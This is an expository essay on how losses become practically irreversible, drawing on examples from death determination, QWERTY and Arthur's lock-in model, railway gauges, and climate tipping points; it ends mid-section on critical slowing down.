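# When a Loss Becomes Practically Irreversible: How the Threshold Is Judged and Forecast in Technology and Institutions

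## What "practically irreversible" means

A loss is practically irreversible when people could still undo it in principle but are very unlikely to do so within the time that matters and at a cost someone will bear. It is theoretically irreversible only if no one could undo it, however much time or money they spent. Suppose a country closes its last yard for building large ships. The drawings survive, steel is on sale, and a new yard would be legal and physically possible. But the welders and naval architects take other work and later retire, the suppliers find other customers, a developer builds flats on the site, and foreign yards deliver good ships on time. Ten years later, the country could still rebuild the yard but is unlikely to.

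When did the loss become practically irreversible, and could anyone have forecast that moment? People have had to ask this about keyboards, railway gauges, ice sheets, oil leases, banknotes, nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons, elected governments, human skills and artificial intelligence. The question is hard because usually no event marks the moment. We can date the closure of the yard, for example, but not the day when reopening it stopped being a serious possibility.

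In such cases, a society loses a capacity to refuse, correct or recover. The capacity to refuse is the ability to decline or stop using something without unbearable consequences. A shop can refuse a payment company only while its customers can pay in some other way. The capacity to correct is the ability to detect an error in a system and fix it. An office that scores benefit claims by software keeps this capacity only if wrong decisions reach someone with the authority to change the software. The capacity to recover is the ability to rebuild something after its loss, which the country with the empty shipyard has nearly lost. A society can lose one capacity and keep the others. The same country may recognize that the closure was a mistake and be free to buy ships from anyone, but still be unable to build one.

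### Older senses of the word

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle (the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm). He asked what kinds of thing each sense applies to, and whether it is purely descriptive or also partly evaluative.

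The thermodynamic sense is the oldest in science and the least useful for sorting losses. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to nineteenth-century debates on heat and entropy. At the scale of everyday objects, it covers practically everything that happens, from a cup of tea cooling to a shipyard closing, because no real process runs perfectly backwards. The medical sense concerns whether bodily functions can come back. In economics, the word refers to sunk costs, which an investor cannot recover by changing course, and the standard example is spending on advertising. Buying a car or an office computer is partly irreversible because it resells for less than it cost, while a bank deposit is reversible.

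The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that every loss is irreversible under some description, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never have a different July. Whether an act counts as irreversible in any of these senses therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, asked what people who worry about irreversible harm have in mind, and found two things. The first is lost flexibility. The loss closes off choices that people may want once they know more, so it can be worth paying to keep options open. The second is the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people feel they have lost something they valued in its own way, which no other good could make up for. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applied both readings to public health, with the overuse of antibiotics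 among his examples.

The two readings can give different verdicts on the same event. If a new shipyard builds ships as good as the old one did, the country has its flexibility back, and the loss is over on the first reading. But someone who valued the old yard as a place and a tradition has recovered nothing. Sunstein notes that even lost forests can come back, sometimes at a prohibitive price, and suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, so that the useful question is what reversal would cost. Knowing the price is enough only for someone who accepts the replanted forest as equivalent to the original. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that even where something can be done to repair a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Anyone who calls a loss reversible therefore has to say what would count as recovering what was lost.

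Irreversibility alone does not make a loss important. Sunstein points out that the loss of a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it.

### The time scale in climate science

Climate scientists define "irreversible" relative to a time scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has defined it twice, and Buhr and colleagues reproduce both definitions. In the fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery from it takes substantially longer than the system took to reach it. The sixth report instead compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest".

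The change looks small, but it can reverse a verdict. Imagine a glacier that shrinks over 100 years and would need 120 to regrow. The way back is only a little longer than the way out, so by the fifth report's comparison the change is reversible. Under the sixth report's wording the answer depends on who is asking. For a town that needs the meltwater within 30 years the loss is irreversible, and for a planner who thinks in millennia it is not. The newer definition obliges its user to name a horizon. (The fifth report named one too, centuries to millennia, but did not measure the recovery against it.)

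The choice of time horizon is partly a moral one. In their review, Buhr and colleagues single out two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also distinguish relative uses of "irreversible", where a change cannot be undone on human time scales but perhaps could be over longer ones, from categorical uses, where it can never be undone, as with extinction. The line between the two uses can shift, since some researchers now claim that technology could bring extinct species back.

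Most authors do not spell all this out. Buhr and colleagues began with 14,705 database records, read 996 articles in full and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no explicit definition. A little over half specified a time scale in decades, centuries or millennia, while 18.7% gave none or a vague one such as "permanent". The review also found that 27.5% warned against an outcome or conveyed urgency. A reader of such an article may learn that a change is irreversible and alarming without learning over what period or for whom it is irreversible.

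The review covers English-language natural science on environmental change and excludes work on combined social and ecological systems, so its percentages cannot be applied to writing about technology or government. There is no obvious reason to expect writers on those subjects to use the word more carefully, as it appears in campaigns there as often as in research.

The IPCC's wording also counts only recovery "due to natural processes", which suits an ice sheet but not a shipyard, which people have to rebuild. For an ice sheet, the physical complication is hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change can require conditions to shift back further than they shifted to cause it. In technology and institutions, somebody nearly always has to choose to begin the work of recovery and pay for it. A state that a system will not leave without such outside help is called lock-in. A definition for these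 cases needs to specify who would do the work and with what budget, as well as how long recovery may take.

### A working definition

A loss is practically irreversible for a given actor, horizon and budget when the probability of restoration falls below a stated level. The actor is whoever might restore what was lost. The horizon, or decision horizon, is the period within which restoration would still be useful. The budget is the most the actor would spend on restoration.

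The probability splits into two factors:

P(restoration in time) = P(someone tries) × P(the attempt succeeds in time, if someone tries)

Suppose a government has a 0.3 chance of ordering a new shipyard within the horizon, and the effort, once ordered, has a 0.5 chance of producing a working yard before the horizon ends. The probability of restoration is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An observer who calls a loss practically irreversible when this probability is below 0.2 would call this one irreversible, while an observer with a threshold of 0.1 would not. If both publish the 0.15 along with their verdicts, readers can see that they agree about the facts and differ only in the threshold.

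The split is useful because the factors rest on different evidence. Whether someone will try depends on politics, money and habit, while the success of an attempt depends on surviving experts, tools, records and suppliers. An engineer who reports that a yard is "perfectly recoverable" is judging only whether an attempt would succeed. Even if she is right and success is certain, the probability of restoration rises only from 0.15 to 0.3. A law that compelled the government to try would instead raise it from 0.15 to 0.5.

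The two factors are not independent, though. Governments try more readily when they expect to succeed, and an attempt in an emergency may have plenty of money but very little time. The second factor therefore has to describe the attempts people would really make, under the conditions that would lead them to try. An estimate based on a well-planned project will often be too high.

Whether a loss can be reversed in time depends on what defence analysts and others call reconstitution time, the time needed to rebuild a lost capability from what remains. Suppose this is 12 years for the yard. If the country needs ships within 5 years, the second factor is zero, and the loss is practically irreversible over that period, however much people want the yard back. Over 30 years, the loss can still be reversed if rebuilding starts within the first 18. After that, the yard can't be restored within the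 30 years, though no visible event marks the change.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that rebuilding always takes 12 years. Rebuilding usually takes longer the later a country starts, because workers retire and tools are scrapped. Suppose each year of delay adds six months to the job, which is fairly mild decay. A project that starts in year *s* then finishes in year *s* + 12 + 0.5*s*, so it must start by year 12 to finish by year 30. That is six years earlier than if the rebuilding time stayed fixed.

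Whether a loss is practically irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it and how much they can spend. A private owner may have no chance of reopening a yard that a state at war would rebuild at any price. In ecology, Buhr and colleagues observe that calling an effect "irreversible" sometimes amounts to deciding that it is too costly to reverse. They cite earlier work on damaged ecosystems, which found that reversibility often depends on costs and public support. They also warn that researchers may judge reversibility over centuries, while land managers may judge it over years or decades.

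Figures like 0.3 and 0.5 are guesses, and multiplying them gives a number that looks more precise than it is. No single outcome can show that 0.15 was right. But if a forecaster names an actor, a time horizon and a standard of restoration, later events can count for or against the forecast, and a long enough series of such forecasts can be scored. A bare claim that a loss "cannot be undone" is much harder to test. Separate factors also let two people who disagree about the total find out which factor they disagree on, and in practice this may be the larger benefit.

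### "Cannot return" and "will not return"

Doctors have had to settle a version of this problem in deciding when a person whose heart has stopped is dead. Surgeons may take organs from such a person only after death, but the organs deteriorate while they wait. In the United States, the number of donors after circulatory death rose from 943 in 2010, or 12% of all deceased donors, to 7,283 in 2024, or 43%, according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026).

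American law defines death with the strict word, "irreversible". In 1981 the rules differed between states, and doctors could pronounce a person dead in Kansas who would count as alive in neighbouring Missouri, according to The New Atlantis (2009). A presidential commission on medical ethics proposed a uniform statute that recognises death as either the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or the irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain. Many states have adopted the language.

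When doctors determine death by circulatory-respiratory criteria, they check whether the loss of function is permanent, not whether it is irreversible. The neurologist James Bernat defines a function as irreversibly lost if it cannot come back and permanently lost if it will not. In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination*, Bernat (2010) argues that once circulation will neither restart by itself nor be restarted by anyone, irreversible loss follows quickly and inevitably. Permanence is therefore a reliable stand-in for irreversibility that doctors can establish sooner. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* explains that, in his view, irreversibility is absolute and independent of anyone's intent, whereas permanence depends on intent and action.

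A resuscitation team might well succeed in the first minutes after a patient's heart stops, but nobody will try if the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. Under the working definition, the chance of an attempt is then zero, so multiplying it by the chance of success also gives zero.

The remaining possibility is that the heart restarts unaided, which the shipyard could not do. Researchers can measure how often this happens. *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (Dhanani, Hornby and colleagues, 2021) followed 631 adults who died after the planned withdrawal of life support in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. The team had complete recordings of heart rhythm and arterial pressure for 480 of them. Reviewers looked for any return of a pulse, even a single weak beat, after at least a minute without one, and found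 it in 67 patients (14%). The longest pause before a restart was 4 minutes 20 seconds. About half of these patients had only one beat, and none of them regained consciousness or survived.

Most protocols require surgeons to wait five minutes, and the result supports that wait with a margin of 40 seconds. No heart restarted after five minutes in the 432 patients whose recordings ran for half an hour, and Dhanani and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of a later restart at under 1%. The finding applies to planned withdrawal of life support. After failed resuscitation, the longest reported pause before a restart is ten minutes. Bedside staff missed most of the restarts, and only five of their reports matched the recordings, so a rule that relied on clinicians' memories would have been based on much weaker evidence.

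No such study can settle whether "will not" is good enough. The philosopher Don Marquis argued that donors after circulatory death are not dead when surgeons take their organs, because their loss of heart function is not yet irreversible. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* likewise argues that if death is by definition a state from which nobody returns, a person whose circulation doctors could still restart is not yet dead. In his reply to Marquis, *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, Bernat accepted that in strict terms such patients are "not unequivocally dead" until the cessation is irreversible. He still defended the practice, arguing that doctors declare death in this way for other patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and that the statute itself refers to accepted medical standards.

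A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, is harder to reconcile with his position. After declaring death, clinicians block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to send blood through the donor's abdomen, or through the chest and abdomen together. This keeps the organs in better condition. In the chest version, the heart may beat again inside the donor. Bernat had a good answer for ordinary heart donation, where the heart restarts in someone else and the donor's own circulation never resumes, but regional perfusion deliberately restarts at least part of the donor's circulation.

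Permanence is a claim about what people will do. *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* lists conditions for declaring death on permanence alone, including that no one will act to restore circulation afterwards. In normothermic regional perfusion, the medical team does act to restore it. The American College of Physicians (2021) recommended a pause in the practice. OPTN's *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2024) found it unclear whether the technique respects the dead donor rule, which requires that donors be dead before surgeons recover their organs. The worry, as the paper puts it, is that the donor meets the criterion for death when doctors declare it, but restarting the circulation then violates that criterion.

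Defenders reply that what matters is the brain, which receives no blood because its arteries are blocked. They therefore consider the donor still dead by neurological criteria, as Currents' *The Ethical Conundrums of Normothermic Regional Perfusion* reports. But nobody has shown that those criteria are met, and OPTN notes that doctors cannot carry out the required tests during the procedure. In a November 2025 safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), OPTN also said that it had verified reports of blood reaching the brain unintentionally, and called such events extremely rare. The following May, its president was still describing new policy as work in progress (Magee, 2026, *A Message to the OPTN Community Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*).

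The objection does not refute the idea of permanence, but it shows that the idea rests on assumptions about technology, knowledge and people's plans. Only new technology or better knowledge can overturn a judgment that something "cannot return", while a change of plan is enough to overturn a judgment that it "will not return". Nearly all losses in technology and institutions are of the second kind, and the people who judge them often control the outcome. For example, a ministry that declares a shipyard beyond recovery and stops paying to store its tools makes recovery less likely. Anyone assessing such a loss has to ask whose decisions the forecast assumes and how firm those decisions are.

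### Collingridge's dilemma

Decisions also change as harm comes to light, which usually happens late. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily steer a young technology but does not yet know what harm it will cause. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The chance that a technology is corrected is the chance that someone tries to correct it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds in time. The first rises with the evidence of harm, while the second falls as users and industries come to depend on the technology. With invented numbers, the product might be 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.05, in the early years, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in the middle years, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the late years. Correction is most likely in the middle years, but even then the chance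 in this example is only one in five.

Collingridge doubted that better foresight would solve this problem. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct by keeping decision-making decentralised, making changes in manageable steps, choosing equipment and infrastructure that can be put to other uses, and ensuring that mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. These measures affect the second factor. If a flexible design raises the late chance of success from 0.1 to 0.6, the late product rises from 0.09 to 0.54, without anyone having to predict what would go wrong. But a plant built for easy conversion may do its main job less well, and small steps give little protection where the first one already does the damage.

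## Keyboards and railway gauges: how a standard becomes locked in

Economists have quantified one form of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. They studied technical standards, such as keyboard layouts or the distance between rails, which become more useful to each user as more people adopt them. They call the result path dependence, which means that people's present options depend on the order of past events as well as on present costs and preferences.

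### David's account of the typewriter

David (1985) asked in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* why computers still had a keyboard layout designed for typewriters. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its metal letter bars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see the result. They also jammed when the typist hit keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY after its first six letters.

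At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters without typebars, which didn't need a layout that prevented jams. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row (where the fingers rest) held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation starts in the late 1880s, when the first teachers of touch typing adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, and as offices bought more of them, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist on another layout was expensive. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the quasi-irreversibility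 of investment.

Manufacturers, by contrast, could change a layout cheaply, and newer designs were lowering the cost further. So they adapted their machines to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. An engineer who examined only the machines in 1895 would have missed the obstacle to changing the layout. The change had never been easier mechanically, but its cost now fell on the typists.

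David also argued that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He pointed to a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s, and to US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining typists on it supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur reduced this kind of competition to a simple model. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out an early version, and the one he published in 1989 became the standard reference. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a large number of adopters, who arrive one at a time in an order nobody can predict. Each adopter has to choose on arrival and keeps the chosen technology for good. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, while the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Their payoffs also rise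 with the number of people who have already made the same choice:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters of A and B, and r and s are the benefits each past adopter adds. Because of the natural preferences, a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S.

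At first everyone follows their own preference. But an S-type will give up B for A as soon as a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, which happens when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

Once A's lead, multiplied by the benefit per adopter, outweighs the S-type's preference for B, both types choose A, and every new choice widens the gap. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this threshold as "a point of no return". B has a matching threshold, beyond which it takes the market.

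Between the thresholds, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. It eventually reaches one threshold or the other. Someone who knew every preference and every payoff could predict that one technology would win, but not which. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become costlier as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which runs out of good dam sites. In that case a large lead shrinks, and the market ends up near an even split whatever the order of arrival. The model also fits many choices that aren't between machines, such as whether a shop accepts a form of payment, and political scientists have applied the idea of path dependence to institutions.

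### A worked example

Suppose each type of adopter values its favourite technology 1.95 more than the other, and each past adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff. A lead of 19 adopters adds 1.9, which is slightly too little to change anyone's choice. A lead of 20 adds 2.0, so everyone then chooses the leading technology and the market locks in.

If A leads by 12, it is 8 steps from lock-in, while B is 32 steps from its own threshold. In a fair random walk, the chance of reaching one threshold first equals the distance to the other divided by the distance between them, so A wins with probability 32/40 = 0.8. The average number of further adopters before lock-in is the product of the two distances, 8 × 32 = 256, although eight R-types in a row would be enough to lock in A.

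| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adopters before lock-in | Subsidy that brings the next S-type back to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 400 | none needed |
| 12 | 0.8 | 256 | none needed |
| 16 | 0.9 | 144 | none needed |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | above 0.05 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | above 4.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | above 8.05 |

A forecaster can therefore make a useful forecast before lock-in. An observer who calls B's defeat practically irreversible when its chance of winning falls below 0.2 would do so at a lead of 13, and an observer with a threshold of 0.1 would wait for a lead of 17. At both points, S-types would still be choosing B. The lock-in itself may be hard to see. If 1,000 people have adopted by then, a lead of 20 means 510 against 490, which would probably look like a close race.

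The cost of reversal keeps rising after lock-in. When A leads by 100, the next S-type loses 10 in network benefits by choosing B and gains 1.95 because she prefers it, so she needs a subsidy of more than 8.05 to choose B. Subsidizing the S-types only stops the lead from growing, because the R-types still choose A. To shrink the lead reliably, someone would also have to pay each R-type more than 11.95 to choose B.

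Suppose a government wants to bring the two technologies level and can pay each newcomer just enough to choose B. Closing a lead of 12 takes 12 adoptions of B in a row. The S-types among them need no payment, so with equal numbers of each type the total comes to about 16. Closing a lead of 100 takes 100 adoptions, and the government has to pay S-types too until the lead falls below 20, for a total of about 514. The larger lead is about eight times the size of the smaller one but costs over thirty times as much to close.

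All these figures depend on knowing how people value the technologies, which is rarely known in advance in real markets. If each past adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, lock-in comes at a lead of 10, so B has already lost at a lead of 12, where a forecaster assuming 0.1 would still give it a one-in-five chance. If each adds only 0.06, the threshold is 33 and A's chance of winning from a lead of 12 is about 0.68. Arthur also noted that both technologies may survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out, at different levels for each. The model also assumes that nobody ever switches, so it leaves out the cost of converting existing users, which is often most of the cost of a real reversal.

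### Was the better keyboard lost?

In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. Several major libraries could not produce the Navy study on which the claim of inferiority rested, and they eventually found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

*Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis's account in the magazine Reason, reports that fourteen Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, who had extra training on QWERTY, began at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the investigators compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that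 averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. The study also does not explain how the Navy chose the typists. According to Earle Strong, who later ran a keyboard test for the US government, the experiment was conducted by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent on his keyboard.

The Navy result therefore deserves little weight, and the remaining evidence suggests a much smaller advantage. Puffert, an economic historian who had been David's research assistant on the QWERTY article, reports two estimates in the survey *Path Dependence*. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still count QWERTY's inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article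 helped to establish.

How long a typist needs to recover the time she spends retraining depends on how much faster she becomes. As a rough calculation, suppose 83 hours of practice bring her back to her old speed and then make her 5% faster. She has to type for 1,660 hours to recover that time, which takes more than three years at two hours a working day. At 10% it takes half as long, which may appeal to a young professional but is still far longer than ten days. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer already had a switch that turned its keyboard into a Dvorak one. Since then, hardware has hardly been an obstacle for a person with her own computer. Anyone willing to practise can still switch from QWERTY, but few people have found it worth doing.

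### When is lock-in a failure?

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. If the formats were equally good and chance decided the winner, the outcome depended on history but left nobody worse off (first degree). If Betamax later proved better in ways buyers could not have known about, buyers had reason to regret their choice but made no mistake given what they knew (second degree). If people knew that Betamax was better and had a workable way to get it, yet ended up with VHS, the market failed (third degree). Liebowitz and Margolis did not think Betamax was better. They argued that only an error someone could have remedied counts as a failure, and that writers on lock-in wrongly infer the third degree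 from the first two.

They expect remediable errors to be rare because someone can profit by correcting them. One of Arthur's own examples shows how. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopters and B is worth 4, but B improves faster, and after 90 adoptions it would be worth 31 against A's 19. Each newcomer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. Now suppose a company owns B and foresees how it will improve. If the values rise in steps of ten adopters, as in Arthur's table, the company could win the first twenty with a discount just above 6 for each of the first ten and just above 3 for each of the next ten, at a total cost of little more than 90. After that B needs hardly any discount, and the company can earn the money back from later adopters, who would gain up to 21 by choosing B over an A that nobody uses.

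That argument requires somebody to own the better technology and foresee its advantage. Arthur's example concerned technologies without such a sponsor, and Puffert argues that limited foresight is typical of the historical cases that interest economists. Nobody could buy the rights to a track gauge, and the early builders did not know what kind of traffic their lines would carry. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call a mistake a failure if it was impossible to foresee and is now too expensive to correct, even though it may have cost society a great deal.

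Liebowitz and Margolis also did not show that QWERTY won because typists found it better. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered. Remington apparently did train typists. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* reports that it offered QWERTY typing courses, and that when it merged with four major rivals in 1893, they all adopted the layout. This looks less like Arthur's random arrivals and more like the purposeful company behaviour that Liebowitz and Margolis stress, although it is little evidence of which layout was best. A forecaster in the 1890s would have learned more from a merger among the leading makers than from a count of typists.

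The two sides barely differ on whether society can still go back. David thinks nobody will organise a general change of keyboard, and Liebowitz and Margolis oppose one because it would cost more than it is worth. Either way, the chance of a reversal is close to zero. They disagree about whether anything of value was lost. Judging by the typing evidence, the loss was probably small.

British coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the small wagons on British railways in 1915, yet they remained in use until the middle of the century. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that larger modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal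 users benefited from them.

Many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the small wagons soon disappeared. The loss was practically irreversible for the railway companies while ownership stayed divided, but the government could reverse it by changing the rules. Whether this was a remediable failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense depends on the cost of changing those rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

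The case fits the argument in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) that a way out of lock-in generally needs a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decision-making. In the paper's simulations of Arthur's model, even very large changes in the network benefits usually failed to dislodge the winner. When a change did come, it was rapid and tended to end in lock-in to the other technology. A return to balanced competition was possible only in a large market.

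### Railway gauge: which choices could people undo?

Railways offer a better test than keyboards, because many countries chose a gauge and some later changed it. The British engineer George Stephenson had used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm) on coal tramways near Newcastle that dated from the time of horse-drawn carts. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert finds that most engineers have favoured a broader one.

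The gauge has long outlasted the early track and trains because a railway almost never replaces all its track and all its trains at once. Any new track or trains have to fit the equipment still in use. Each company also wants to use the same gauge as its neighbours, so that trains can run on both lines.

Arthur's model needs an adjustment for railways, because a railway benefits mainly from sharing a gauge with the lines it connects to, and much less from how widely that gauge is used worldwide. Different gauges could therefore become standard in different regions. Many early builders were thinking of local traffic and did not see this as a problem. It became one when the regional networks grew until they met, and through traffic had to cross a break of gauge.

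By the 1870s, six gauges were in wide use in North America. But once demand for long-distance traffic grew, the continent's railways moved quickly to a common standard. Puffert attributes this partly to companies that combined lines into interregional systems and partly to cooperation among companies that stayed independent.

An invented example shows why both would help. Ten companies share an unusual gauge, next to a much larger network that uses the standard one. Each company earns 1 from every other company in the group with which it can exchange trains. Converting to the standard gauge would cost a company 4 and earn it 8 from the larger network. A company that converts alone also loses the 9 it earns from its partners, so it ends up 5 worse off. If all ten convert together, they keep their partners and each gains 4. Conversion is profitable only if at least seven companies convert together.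 A single company that owned seven of the lines would therefore convert them without needing the others to agree, and ten separate companies could all convert profitably by agreeing on a date. But if the lines grow until conversion costs 9 each, the companies would lose money even if all ten converted together.

Under the working definition, mergers and agreements between railways raise both the chance that someone tries to change the gauge and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Growth in the network lowers both by making the change more expensive. Even a single owner may be slow to change, as Britain's Great Western Railway was when it kept its own gauge for more than half a century, until 1892.

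Spain's railway gauge differs from France's, and the difference became more costly as the Spanish economy joined that of the European Union. By then the Spanish network was large. Puffert, whose survey draws on work up to about 2003, gives an estimate of 5 billion dollars for conversion and reports that this cost had ruled it out. He finds that breaks of gauge have also lasted in other places where the network with the unusual gauge had become large and expensive to convert before anyone saw the value of converting it.

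Even so, a long delay is weak evidence that a loss is permanent. Australia and India had lived with several gauges for about a century before they made substantial progress on the problem. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that the past would continue would have been right for decades and then increasingly wrong. The forecaster would have learned more by comparing the cost of conversion with the value of through traffic, and by asking who could make the railways act together.

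In all these conversions, the railway also gained connections by adopting its neighbours' gauge, a benefit that switching to a new keyboard lacks. The network benefits that once kept the old gauge in place now help offset the cost of replacing it. A railway that converts to a better gauge nobody else uses gets no such benefit. According to Puffert, wherever countries have resolved a mixture of gauges, one of the earliest gauges has become the standard. Many railway engineers would still choose a broader gauge than Stephenson's if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

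## Ocean currents and ice sheets: forecasting a threshold from data

In Arthur's model, anyone who knows the adopters' payoffs can calculate the lead at which a market locks in. Earth scientists rarely know an ocean current or an ice sheet that well, so they look for signs of an approaching threshold in measurements of the system. They have taken this kind of forecasting as far as any other field has. Their best-known attempt, a predicted date for the collapse of an Atlantic current, has met detailed criticism.

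### Three properties of a tipping point

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reviews how different disciplines use the term "tipping point" and reserves it for changes that have self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. People commonly use the term for almost any sudden change.

In a self-reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change of the same kind. Whether the change keeps growing or levels off depends on the loop gain, which is the further change that one unit of change produces. In the Arctic, 1°C of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water then absorbs more sunlight and adds another 0.3 to 0.5°C. Because this gain of 0.3 to 0.5 is below 1, each round adds less warming than the last, and the total settles at roughly 1.4 to 2°C. If the gain were above 1,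 each round would add more than the last, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a squeal.

Threshold behaviour means that a small change in conditions can cause a large change in the system. The threshold is seldom one fixed number. Abrams and colleagues explain that the amount of deforestation that would make the Amazon rainforest collapse depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. The forest might survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth under others.

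Persistence is a form of lock-in where the system stays in its new state even when conditions return to the values at which it tipped. The review prefers this word to "irreversibility" because people may still be able to reverse the change. A lake that algae have turned cloudy can become clear again, but usually only if nutrient pollution falls far below the level at which the lake turned cloudy, or if someone removes the sediment. An ice sheet is much harder to restore. According to Global Tipping Points (2023), Greenland's lost ice could in principle grow back, but this would take far longer than the melting and require temperatures below pre-industrial levels. Climate scientists define irreversibility by time scale, and by that definition the loss is irreversible for anyone now alive.

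### Why the way back is longer

A short equation can produce all three properties:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current, and m stands for outside conditions. The left side is the rate at which x changes. The term x is the self-reinforcing feedback, and −x³ keeps x from growing without limit.

The system rests wherever the right side equals zero. With m = 0, this happens at x = 1, 0 and −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. The state at 0 is unstable, so a small push sends the system towards 1 or −1.

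Suppose the system starts at x = 1 and conditions slowly worsen, so that m falls. The upper stable state moves down and the unstable state moves up until they meet and disappear. They meet where the slope of the right side, 1 − 3x², is zero, which gives x = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The system can rest there only if m equals x³ − x, or about −0.385. Once m falls below that value, x drops to about −1.15.

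Returning m to 0 does not bring the system back, because the lower state still exists and x settles at −1. The lower state disappears only when m rises above +0.385. Because of this gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, a fall of 0.385 in m caused the collapse, but reversing it takes a rise of 0.77, twice as much.

### Warning signs

As the threshold approaches, the system recovers more slowly from small shocks, which Earth scientists call critical slowing down. If a shock moves x a small distance from its resting state, the equation implies that the distance shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate is 2 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0.577, where the upper state disappears.

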